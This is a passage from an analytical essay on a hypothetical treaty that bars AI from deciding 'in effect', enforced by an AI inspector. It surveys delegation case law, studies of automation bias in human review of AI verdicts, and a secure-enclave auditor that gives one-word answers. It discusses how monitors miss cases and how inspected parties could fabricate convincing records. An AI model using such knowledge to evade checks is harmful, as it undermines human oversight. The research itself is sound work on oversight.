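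Aghion and Tirole also distinguish hard information, which the recipient can verify at once, from soft information, which she can only treat as a suggestion. The difference does not matter in most of their analysis, since an uninformed principal approves the proposal either way. But they note that if one of the options would be harmful, an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent gives her hard information that rules it out. A commission could likewise refuse to condemn anyone until it had seen evidence that excluded the innocent explanations. An AI inspector that can send only a one-word verdict could never meet that demand, because such a verdict is soft information.

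The economists' main argument for delegation does not apply to software. In their model, a manager who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so the boss may gain by overruling him less often. Being reversed by the commission this year will not make an AI inspector read fewer files next year. Checking less would save the commission work, but it would not affect how thoroughly the inspector works.

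### How courts have treated scores, advice and delegation

Courts have faced this problem when one organisation supplied a judgment and another acted on it. In the case before the CJEU, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA's scores estimate the probability that a person will do something, such as repay a loan. It told OQ her score and explained its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It defended itself with the instrument view, saying that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

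EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself such a decision when the score plays a determining role in whether a bank grants credit. It relied on a German court's observation that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The law forbids such decisions unless an exception applies, for example where national law authorises them and sets safeguards.

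The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could produce scores without following the rules on automated decisions or explaining to OQ how it had calculated hers. The bank could not explain it either, because it generally would not have the information. The same gap would exist if Arden and Belmark's commission ruled against a company on the basis of a one-word verdict. If the company asked for reasons, the commission could give none beyond the verdict.

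The ruling supports the transfer view but does not prove it for treaties. The Court was interpreting a law that protects individuals, and it read the word "decision" broadly in part to make that protection effective. It also did not hold that banks had stopped deciding. Under its reasoning, the score and the refusal can both be decisions, which suggests that a new body can gain authority without the old one losing all of it.

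American courts ask a related question when a federal agency lets someone else do part of its work. In US Telecom v. FCC (2004), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed a plan by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Congress had told the FCC to determine which parts of their networks the established telephone companies must share with competitors, based on whether competitors would be "impaired" without them. For the switches that serve homes and small businesses, the FCC thought the answer varied between markets, so it left the detailed determinations to state commissions.

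The states had almost unlimited discretion to define the markets, and they often also had to judge whether competition was feasible there. A company that disliked the result could ask the FCC for a ruling, but had no assurance of when or whether the FCC would respond.

The D.C. Circuit struck down the FCC's plan, rejecting the agency's description of the states' role as fact-finding. The court accepted that an agency may use outsiders to gather facts, such as a contractor that surveyed treatment centres and passed the results to the agency that certified them. It also accepted that an agency may take advice if it makes the final decisions itself. But the states were defining markets and applying a general standard to particular circumstances, which the judges regarded as crucial decisions. They added that an agency may not "rubber-stamp" other people's decisions under the guise of seeking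 advice, and that vague assertions of final review do not make an unlawful delegation lawful.

Stephenson (2023) writes in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* that the law on the subject had been a "confusing mess" until the court's opinion brought order to it. The court's distinction applies fairly directly to AI inspectors. A system that reports that managers signed 388 forms within a minute is gathering facts. If it concludes from this that AI made the decisions, it is applying a general standard to particular facts, which crosses the court's line unless the commission then makes the decision for itself.

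The judges worried less about an agency's own subordinates, because the agency clearly remains responsible for what they do. They wrote that when outsiders decide, it may be less clear who is accountable, and the outsiders may pursue their own goals. An AI system that a single ministry runs and can correct might count as a subordinate. The AI inspector that Arden and Belmark build together is closer to an outsider, because neither government can correct it alone.

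Twenty-one years later the instrument view did better. American telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor customers, schools and libraries. Each quarter a private non-profit corporation, the Administrator, projects the programmes' costs and adds up the companies' expected revenue. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then sets the rate the companies must pay. Under its regulations the rate is "deemed approved" 14 days after publication. In a brief to the Supreme Court, *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*, the Reason Foundation argued that the Administrator exercised substantial federal power, because its projections took effect automatically if the FCC did nothing in that time.

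The Supreme Court rejected that description in its 6–3 decision in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025) (SCOTUSblog, *Schools, Health & Libraries Broadband Coalition v. Consumers' Research*). The majority explained that before the 14 days begin, the FCC has already received the projections weeks in advance, revised them if necessary, and calculated and published the rate. When the 14 days run out, the FCC only loses a last chance to change its mind.

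The challengers also complained that the FCC approved the projections too automatically. The majority replied that it was enough legally that the projections could not take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given", however often the FCC revised them. A low rate of revision is also hard to interpret. The FCC might not be paying attention, but the Administrator might equally be sharing its figures informally beforehand and settling any differences in private, or the job might be so narrow that there is little to disagree about. Aghion and Tirole give a similar warning about counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, since subordinates do not propose what they know will be refused.

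This judgment gives an AI inspector less support than it first appears to. The Supreme Court stressed the FCC's firm control over the Administrator. The FCC appoints the board and approves the budget, and anyone with a grievance can have the FCC consider the matter afresh. The Administrator may not make policy, and must ask the FCC for guidance if a rule is unclear or does not cover a situation. An AI inspector whose only output is "complied" or "did not comply" has to settle every unclear point itself, and the commission never learns which points were unclear.

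American constitutional law is a lenient test of who has real authority. *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* calls the related doctrine on how much power Congress may delegate "remarkably lax". The Supreme Court has used that doctrine to strike down a statute only twice, both times in 1935.

In both American cases the FCC claimed to make the final decision, yet it lost the first and won the second. The cases differed in how much the outside body had to interpret and how certain the FCC was to look at the result. An AI inspector would resemble the Administrator if it compared signing times with a limit written into the agreement, and the state commissions if it had to judge whether a manager had really made a decision.

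### What counts as letting AI decide

A delegation limit that bars AI from deciding "in effect" requires this kind of interpretation. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with economists' models of monitoring, in which both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as cheating on taxes or embezzling from a company. In those models, more checking produces better behaviour. Arden and Belmark, however, may have different ideas of what a person has to do to decide.

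One manager in the Belmark company attended weekly meetings about a new model for six weeks, read the safety tests as they came in and made up her mind on the Thursday. On the Friday the AI system recommended release, and she signed the form twenty seconds later. An inspector would conclude that the AI decided if he considered only the time she spent on the form, but that she decided if he considered the time she spent on the question. He could also ask whether she would have signed if the AI system had recommended against release, or whether she knew enough to reject its advice. Each of these is a reasonable test of who decided, and they can give different answers about the same manager.

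That no manager departed from a recommendation all year is little help in judging whether the managers handed over the decision. The Supreme Court's explanations for the FCC's low rate of revision would also fit the company. Its managers may have stopped thinking, they may have raised their objections while the AI system was still preparing its advice, or nearly all of the 400 releases may have been minor updates that nobody would have opposed. Better records could help to choose between these explanations, but they would not show how much thought a person must give to a minor update for the decision to be hers.

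Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes using secure AI systems as trusted intermediaries, which would receive sensitive information and help groups hold each other to account. A reader objected in 2026 that generative AI makes plausible evidence easy to produce, so such a system might certify fabrications. One of the proposal's developers agreed that the problem was hard and suggested that the monitoring system should explore for itself, perhaps with cameras, robots and internet access, because a fake world that survives active probing is much harder to build than a fake document.

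The reader accepted this for physical facts but doubted that it applied to what agreements depend on, such as commitments, intentions and the difference between compliance and evasion. These are matters of language and interpretation, which a camera cannot record. The reader asked whether the system risked becoming "an interpretive laundering mechanism rather than a truth-tracking one". Laundering here seems to mean that a contestable reading of a rule enters the system through its training or instructions and comes out as an apparently factual report, and nobody who relies on the report can see that someone chose the reading.

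This could happen to Arden and Belmark without bad faith. To train the AI inspector, a contractor might label a few thousand sample decisions as "human" or "AI", and in doubtful cases label any decision signed within a minute as "AI". The system would learn a definition of deciding that neither government had discussed. Once it was applying that definition to two million ministry decisions a year, officials would start to treat the definition as the meaning of the agreement and arrange their work to fit it.

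The developer replied that a smart system can draw inferences from what cameras show, but conceded that states that are very hard to observe were not the main use. The main purpose, the developer said, was to widen the range of things people can make agreements about. The developer is right that inference can help. A capable AI inspector could learn from calendars, drafts and messages that the manager had followed the model for six weeks, which is far more than a timestamp shows. This improves the finding but cannot supply the missing definition, because the two governments may agree about everything she did and still disagree about whether it was enough.

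The concession matters more for delegation limits, because the developer says this sort of monitoring was not mainly intended for such agreements. It would suit an agreement on how many chips a company may own much better, since people dispute the number of chips far less than they dispute what it means to decide.

The negotiators could do the interpreting themselves before the inspection starts. They might require a manager to open the test results at least a day before signing, write down her reasons in her own words and record any disagreement with the AI system. The AI inspector would then check only whether she had done these things, and the instrument view would describe its role well. But as with any fixed test, a company can pass this one while AI continues to decide. For instance, it could have an AI system draft the manager's reasons.

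To catch such a company, the agreement needs wording like "in effect", which somebody has to apply case by case. An open rule like this is harder to evade than a precise one, but it shifts more of the interpretation from the negotiators to whoever inspects. Arden and Belmark want the open rule because they distrust each other, and they want an AI inspector to apply it in private for the same reason. The transfer view is most convincing under the same conditions that make the AI inspector attractive.

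### The delegation limit applied to its own inspector

Suppose the commission receives the 1,000 cases from the earlier example in its first year. Its reviewers form their own view in 50 of them, and it approves 931 verdicts as they arrive. At the Belmark company, managers spent more than a minute on 12 of 400 releases. If we generously assume that they thought for themselves in all 12, people exercised independent judgment over 3% of the company's releases and 5% of the commission's cases. The AI inspector reported that the company had broken the delegation limit, and anyone who applied the same standard to the commission would have to report it too.

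Under the instrument view, the commission did not hand over the decision, because it had the right to reject every verdict and chose to trust its source. But the same reasoning would clear the company, whose managers had the right to reject every recommendation. A Belmark ministry could then let AI choose whom to detain as long as an official signed each order, and the ban on AI deciding "in effect" would add nothing to the ban on AI deciding officially. Under the transfer view, the ban on deciding "in effect" does add something, but the commission has handed over the judgment of compliance. The two governments cannot consistently apply the transfer view to the company and the instrument view to themselves unless they can point to a relevant difference between the two cases.

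They might say, correctly, that the limit does not apply to the commission because it covers only detentions and releases of AI models. The commission has broken no rule, but the reason for the limit still applies. Governments that fear losing human influence over who goes to prison also have reason to fear losing it over who has violated a treaty, especially if sanctions may follow.

They might also say that the commission, unlike a manager signing a release, still has to decide how to respond to a breach. The delays over Iran show that this is a substantial power, and it would be wrong to say that the AI inspector ran the agreement. But in most cases the AI inspector alone would determine whether there had been a breach, and when it reported that a party had complied, the commission would have nothing to respond to.

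A better answer is that both governments consented to the AI inspector. The D.C. Circuit would have allowed the FCC to delegate its decision to outsiders if Congress had authorised it, and EU law lets member states authorise automated decisions with suitable safeguards, including the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the result. In both systems, permission makes the delegation lawful, but it is still a delegation. Arden and Belmark could likewise list their AI inspector as a conditional exception to the limit, instead of maintaining that it decides nothing.

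They would also have to decide who inspects the commission. If the AI inspector examined the commission's records along with everyone else's, it would be judging whether people relied too heavily on it, and the commission would then have to decide whether to rely on that finding. Human auditors could do this one inspection, because the minutes and times of 1,000 rulings are a small file and need not contain Belmark's secrets. The auditors would still have to say how long a delegate must think about a case before she counts as having decided it herself.

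## Do human reviewers catch the mistakes of automated systems?

People who review an AI system's answers catch some of its mistakes but approve many others, even with the evidence in front of them. In some recent experiments, they caught fewer than half. The analysts who check computer-generated lists of seismic events for the nuclear test ban correct far more mistakes and reject over half of the listed events, but a treaty commission would find it hard to copy their working conditions.

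In the Arden–Belmark design, the secure enclave keeps the files from the reviewers. If the commission could instead open everything the AI inspector had read, whether its review was meaningful would depend largely on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output when other evidence should raise doubt. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them. Delegates would make an error of commission if they endorsed a false accusation, and an error of omission if they never looked into a company that the AI inspector had wrongly cleared.

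### Checking a language model's answers

In an experiment described in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with advice from a large language model. The advice raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. That average doesn't show how often physicians who had been wrong switched to the model's correct answer, or how often physicians who had been right kept their answer when the model's was incorrect.

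When the model cited a source that supported its answer, physicians adopted 77% of its correct recommendations, compared with 34% without one, but resisted only 35% of its incorrect ones, compared with 92%. The participants judged whether a source was supportive, so some may have rated it generously because they already believed the model. Still, reviewers would probably place the same trust in an AI inspector that attached a document to each verdict. For example, a form with a manager's signature supports the verdict that a person made the decision, but that verdict can still be wrong.

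Logical reasoning is closer to applying a rule to facts. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested it with questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, on which the AI system was right 60% of the time. Of the kinds of support the researchers tried, explanations written by a language model worked best. People who read them agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers but recovered from only 47.5% of its incorrect ones.

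Some reviewers also abandon a correct answer for an incorrect one after reading an AI system's analysis. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), some participants did this even though overall accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read the analysis. In their written reasons, some said that they trusted the AI as an expert source. Others had focused on a single detail that the analysis emphasised, or on a bad outcome that it described vividly. An inspection report that opened with the 388 quick signatures could similarly keep a delegate from asking what the managers had been doing all month.

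Warning people that the system makes mistakes is not enough to prevent this. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The first of their two studies gave 192 participants questions that were hard for people without special training. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly. Neither of the simple review procedures they tested gave an overall advantage, although people who first read arguments for both possible answers did better when the model was wrong. In the second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the incorrect ones.

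Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either the model alone or people alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suspect that successful participants mostly answered what they already knew and accepted the model's answer to everything else. If so, reviewers add most when they know something the system does not. For instance, a former Belmark official on the commission might know that her old ministry makes all its decisions at a Tuesday meeting and fills in the forms on Wednesday.

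### Explanations and evidence

Asking an AI inspector for its reasons may not help reviewers catch its mistakes, because an explanation can persuade people of a wrong answer as well as a right one. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews trials of AI advice to physicians, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the harm.

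Raw evidence did better in a series of experiments at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. In the first round, 475 people recruited online checked 1,918 sentences. Their individual answers were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority votes were right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

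The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement among its answers to measure its confidence. They let the AI decide wherever its confidence exceeded 62% and gave people the remaining 280 sentences. On those, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so splitting the work this way raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then varied the help people received with the difficult sentences. Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right, did no harm when it was wrong, and brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. When the display included the AI's explanation, confidence and label of "accurate" or "inaccurate", people relied on the AI too much. As people improved with practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the more leading forms of help began to make their performance worse.

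If the files were open, Arden and Belmark could have their AI inspector give reviewers the relevant documents but withhold its verdict until the reviewers had written down their own. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to commit to an answer first.

Sending reviewers only the doubtful cases is riskier than the accuracy figures suggest. In the DeepMind experiment, the AI alone decided 85% of the sentences. The published figures imply that it made about 236 mistakes in total, about 111 of them in sentences that people checked. It was confident about the other 125, so no person looked at them. A company that had learned to produce convincing records would be trying to cause these confident mistakes.

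Designers can instead have a system withhold its answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians on cases where the AI's prediction was wrong. Working alone, the clinicians diagnosed 63% of these cases correctly, compared with 53% when they saw the wrong prediction and 62% when the system withheld uncertain predictions. But withholding predictions also led to more missed diagnoses, perhaps because some clinicians took the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. If an AI inspector returned "no verdict" on a ministry, delegates might likewise take that as a finding that the ministry had complied.

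### How much expertise helps

The best-known evidence on experts comes from radiology. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

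| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as beginners, but they still got most of those cases wrong. The researchers made up the advice, and 12 errors in 40 is presumably far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. The result is still a warning for a commission that would learn to trust its inspector in the same way, after seeing it get a run of early cases right.

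Other studies of experts are more encouraging. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read cases with and without AI in a randomised crossover trial. AI help made them more accurate, and they adopted an incorrect AI output in a way that met the trial's strict definition of harm in only 12 readings, 0.2% of the total. That total includes readings in which the AI was right, so the percentage does not show how often pathologists rejected a wrong output. An AI that was rarely wrong could produce the same low figure even if pathologists accepted every output.

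*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that physicians in a working clinic were copying a chatbot's patient summaries into their notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a summary from the notes of those who had not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the study did not test what happens when the summary is wrong.

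Motivation may explain part of the difference between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find automation bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine used similar conditions, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Diplomats would have a stake in the verdict, but like the online workers, most would lack expertise in the task, because few would know how a Belmark software company releases a model.

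*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to corroborate. A delegate can confirm a signing time in a moment, but she might have to read a year of correspondence to confirm that an AI system in effect chose which suspects to detain.

### When review makes verdicts worse

Reviewers can also overturn verdicts that were right. Let p be the share of verdicts that the AI inspector gets right, r the share of those that reviewers leave alone, and c the share of wrong verdicts that they correct. After review, the share of correct verdicts is

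p·r + (1 − p)·c

and review improves on accepting everything only if it corrects more verdicts than it spoils:

(1 − p)·c > p·(1 − r)

In the LSAT experiment r was 0.892 and c was 0.475. With those values, review helps if the AI is right less than about 81% of the time and does harm if it is right more often. For 1,000 verdicts, the results would be:

| AI right without review | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled | Right after review |
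|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 65 | 73% |
| 80% | 95 | 86 | 81% |
| 95% | 24 | 103 | 87% |
| 99% | 5 | 107 | 89% |

The calculation assumes that reviewers would treat a better system the same way they treated this one. They would probably overturn fewer of its verdicts, both right and wrong.

The pattern fits the results of *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. Recchia and colleagues summarise its results. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision-making tasks. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding people usually lowered accuracy when the AI was better. The overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only experiments from 2022 and 2023.

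Trials with newer models have done little to settle the question. According to *AI Consilium*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in one randomised trial, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a second trial, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer. A randomised trial in 2026 found that AI help improved diagnosis, but again physicians and AI together did not clearly outperform AI alone.

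If the AI inspector is good, the commission should want its reviewers to overturn a verdict only on strong grounds, such as a document that the AI inspector misread. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the reviewers were showing such restraint or simply approving verdicts without checking them.

### Looking for rare mistakes

Reviewers of an accurate system also have few mistakes to find, and people are bad at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for a tool in pictures of jumbled objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. After a long run of pictures without a tool, they gave up each search sooner.

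In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) later found that the effect largely vanished when people could take back a hasty answer, which suggests that some of the misses were slips of the hand. But Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar effect among radiologists. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers when test mammograms were mixed into a clinic's ordinary work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when half of the mammograms in a session showed cancer.

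If most parties obey the delegation limit, violations will be rare, and violations that the AI inspector wrongly clears will be even rarer. Suppose it clears 1,000 ministries and companies and is wrong about ten. Reviewers who missed 30% of the mistakes would let three violators go, and reviewers who missed 7% would usually let one go or none. These miss rates may not apply to compliance files, which take longer to read than a picture takes to glance at and give reviewers more time to reconsider. But the cause of the misses probably does apply, because a reviewer who has read 200 files without finding an error will expect the next one to be clean. Planted violations, which are fabricated breaches placed among real records, would give reviewers more to find.

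### Michigan's fraud findings

Governments have already used automated systems to accuse people of breaking rules. From October 2013 to August 2015 the US state of Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to identify people who had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. In some cases the computer made the decision alone, and in others it passed the case to an investigator. The state later reviewed the cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

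| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% error rate often given in news reports comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The final figures are more useful because they include the cases that involved people. They suggest that investigators removed many false accusations but let about 10,000 through. The comparison is rough because the state did not assign cases at random, so investigators may have received easier or harder cases than those the computer handled alone.

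The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) helps explain why the investigators missed so much. It covers 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement, of which the agency had reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. If someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining seven, averaging would make it look as if she had earned about $460 a week while claiming. An investigator who accepted the averaging could check every figure in her file and still conclude that she had lied.

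Reviewers are therefore unlikely to catch a mistake in a method that they share with the system. If an AI inspector treated any decision signed within a minute as made by AI, and the commission's manual contained the same rule, reviewers would keep confirming the inspector's verdicts. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something that was not in the file, so a review of the file alone could not have found it.

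Most of the reversals in the full review had a further cause. People had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. In those cases, the finding of an overpayment was correct but the verdict of fraud was wrong. A verdict on a delegation limit could go wrong in the same way.

In August 2015, Michigan stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone. A group of claimants sued over lost wages, tax refunds and other assets, and the State of Michigan (2022) announced a settlement. The settlement was worth $20 million, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), and the claimants had waited nearly nine years for it.

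### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx to decide whether certain tests and treatments were medically necessary. Patients who sued the company allege that PxDx flagged claims that did not match preset criteria and that Cigna's doctors then rejected them in batches without opening the patients' files. They say the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that pace, the Arden–Belmark commission would take 20 minutes to reach its 1,000 verdicts.

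Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and a California law allows only a licensed health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Both rules resemble a delegation limit. Cigna argued that its doctors reviewed the claims and approved or denied them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected Cigna's reading of the plan, under which an algorithm could decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button". The judge added that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

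The order does not establish that any of this happened, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, as Courthouse News explains. The judge also dismissed some claims, including those of three patients because PxDx had not handled their cases. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an algorithm and describes it as a way to speed up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. The company called ProPublica's original report "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet.

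The court papers also don't give an error rate to compare with Michigan's. Quick denials may be correct if the criteria are simple and the doctors chose them carefully. The case is more useful as evidence that it can take years to establish whether people or a system made a decision, even with subpoenas and sworn testimony. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers were still questioning its witnesses, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Trial was set for November 2027.

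The evidence is less clear on how much time a reviewer needs. Participants in Jain and colleagues' first experiment spent a little over two minutes on each sentence and were wrong a quarter of the time. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which found that people are more prone to automation bias when they have a lot to think about at once. Nobody has published a test of how accuracy changes with the time allowed for a compliance verdict.

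### The test ban analysts

The International Data Centre provides the strongest evidence that people can correct an automated system over many years. Its analysts correct the test ban treaty's automatic event lists, and they rejected more than 58% of the automatic events in the data used by *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026).

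Analysts can do this because they also consider the stations that recorded nothing, while the software builds an event only from the stations that detected a signal. If the supposed earthquake should have shaken a sensitive station nearby and that station was quiet, the event is probably false.

Analysts also add events that the computers miss. *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026) examines the bulletin for the day after a very large earthquake in eastern Russia. The bulletin includes signals that analysts found by hand and that were too weak for the automatic detectors. Analysts have no formal standard for these additions beyond their experience and their instruction not to miss events of concern. Figures for how many events analysts add or alter overall are harder to find than the rejection rate.

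A high rejection rate does not prove that the analysts are right, since the bulletin they produce is also the standard for judging the automatic list. Tests with another method suggest that they miss events too. *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (2011) describes a search for aftershocks that compared recordings with those of known earthquakes and proposed 71 additional events. An experienced analyst reviewed 40 of them and confirmed 37 as new events that belonged in the bulletin. One of the others was already in the bulletin, but the method had misplaced it by some 2,000 kilometres.

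The analysts have several advantages over the reviewers in most of the experiments. They see the raw recordings as well as the computer's conclusion, and are trained to read them. Checking is their job, and they get time for the hard cases. *International Data Centre* (2012) estimates that they spend at least half of their working time searching for enough stations and comparing alternative solutions for the smallest events. They can also learn later that they were wrong, when a new method finds events they missed or a government with its own seismologists disagrees.

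Arden and Belmark could pay for training and time, and they could open the files if they gave up some secrecy. Two of the analysts' advantages would be harder to reproduce. One is that the automatic list is wrong so often that nobody who works with it would trust it. An AI inspector good enough for a treaty would be right far more often, so its reviewers would not be reminded every day that it can be wrong. This advantage may shrink in seismology too as the software improves, since the 2026 work on the rejected events aims to build the analysts' knowledge into the automatic system.

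The two kinds of review also differ in feedback. A second network of instruments can confirm where and when an earthquake happened. If a reviewer decides that a Belmark manager made up her own mind about a release, no later measurement will show whether he was right. He might learn that someone forged the minutes of her meetings, but if the record is honest, the only check on his judgment is another person's judgment.

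## How can people check a verdict when they may not see the evidence?

People who are not allowed to open an inspected party's files can still confirm which program read them, though this does not show that the program's verdict is right. They can also plant fabricated breaches among the records and count how many the AI inspector reports. This shows how often the inspector misses a breach, but not whether it missed one in a particular company.

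The test ban analysts can look at the raw recordings, but Arden and Belmark's commission receives only what leaves the secure enclave. This will be true in every case unless the two governments let human auditors read the files and then isolate the auditors.

### An auditor that answers in one word

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes a prototype in which an AI auditor inside a secure enclave reads private files and answers an outsider's questions about them. The system uses three AI programs. One plans the questions for the outsider, one hands over files for their owner, and the auditor works between them in the enclave. If Arden used it to inspect the Belmark company that released 400 models in a year, an audit would run like this:

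1. The company issues a signed ticket that sets limits, for example 40 questions in a session and 50 requests for files per question.
2. The company starts the auditor in the enclave. The hardware signs a statement of exactly which program is running, and both sides compare it with the published source code.
3. The company computes a fingerprint of every file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. It commits to the full list before the questions begin.
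4. Arden's program sends a question, such as whether the records show that a manager opened the safety tests for model 212 before signing.
5. The auditor lists, searches and opens files. It checks each one against its fingerprint and stops the audit if they do not match.
6. The auditor answers True, False, Unsure or Error. A filter blocks anything else, so Arden gets no explanation.
7. Arden's program uses the answer to choose its next question, until it is satisfied or has no questions left.
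8. The auditor writes a full log of the questions, the files it read and its reasons. It encrypts the log so that only the company can open it, and gives both sides a copy.

The company must countersign each answer before Arden receives it, so that the company can't later deny which files it supplied. But the company then learns of an unfavourable answer first and could refuse to sign. Arden would notice the missing answer, and the agreement would have to specify whether a refusal counts against the company.

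The sealed log mainly protects the company, which can open it to show where the auditor's reasoning went wrong if the auditor wrongly accuses it. If the auditor wrongly clears the company, the company benefits from the mistake and is the only party that can read the log to find it. Rowstron expects that a court could compel the company to produce its records, but two rival states would first have to agree on when someone may open the log.

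### Eighty bits

One-word answers limit how much Arden can learn about the files. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An answer with four possible values carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 40 questions reveal at most

40 × log₂ 4 = 40 × 2 = 80 bits

Counting the possible outcomes gives the same result. Forty answers with four possible values each can form 4⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁰ different sequences, about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Arden receives only one of those sequences, however it chooses its questions.

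Eighty bits is about ten typed characters. That is too little for Arden to steal a 256-bit secret key, which would still have at least 176 unknown bits after the audit, or the weights of an AI model, which run to many billions of bits. But a small secret can be valuable, and Arden could find out which of the 400 releases the company considers its most dangerous with nine yes-or-no questions, because nine answers can distinguish 2⁹ = 512 possibilities.

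The limit also applies to each session separately, so ten sessions could reveal 800 bits. It doesn't count anything Arden might infer from how long each answer takes. Rowstron suggests a constant response time, such as 20 minutes, to prevent this, but did not build it. He also suggests letting the company approve each question in advance. That would protect small secrets, but the company could then reject the questions it least wanted to answer.

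The same 80-bit limit rules out an explanation. A page of written reasons contains roughly 2,000 bits even after very good compression, which is 25 times what Arden may receive.

### The trial on 21 papers

Rowstron tried the prototype on the code that accompanied 21 computer science papers. The code was public, but he treated it as private. For each paper, the questioning program asked the auditor between 23 and 54 smaller questions to settle five matters. Each audit took between about 20 and 85 minutes. Seven audits needed more than 40 questions, so a thorough audit could reveal more than 80 bits.

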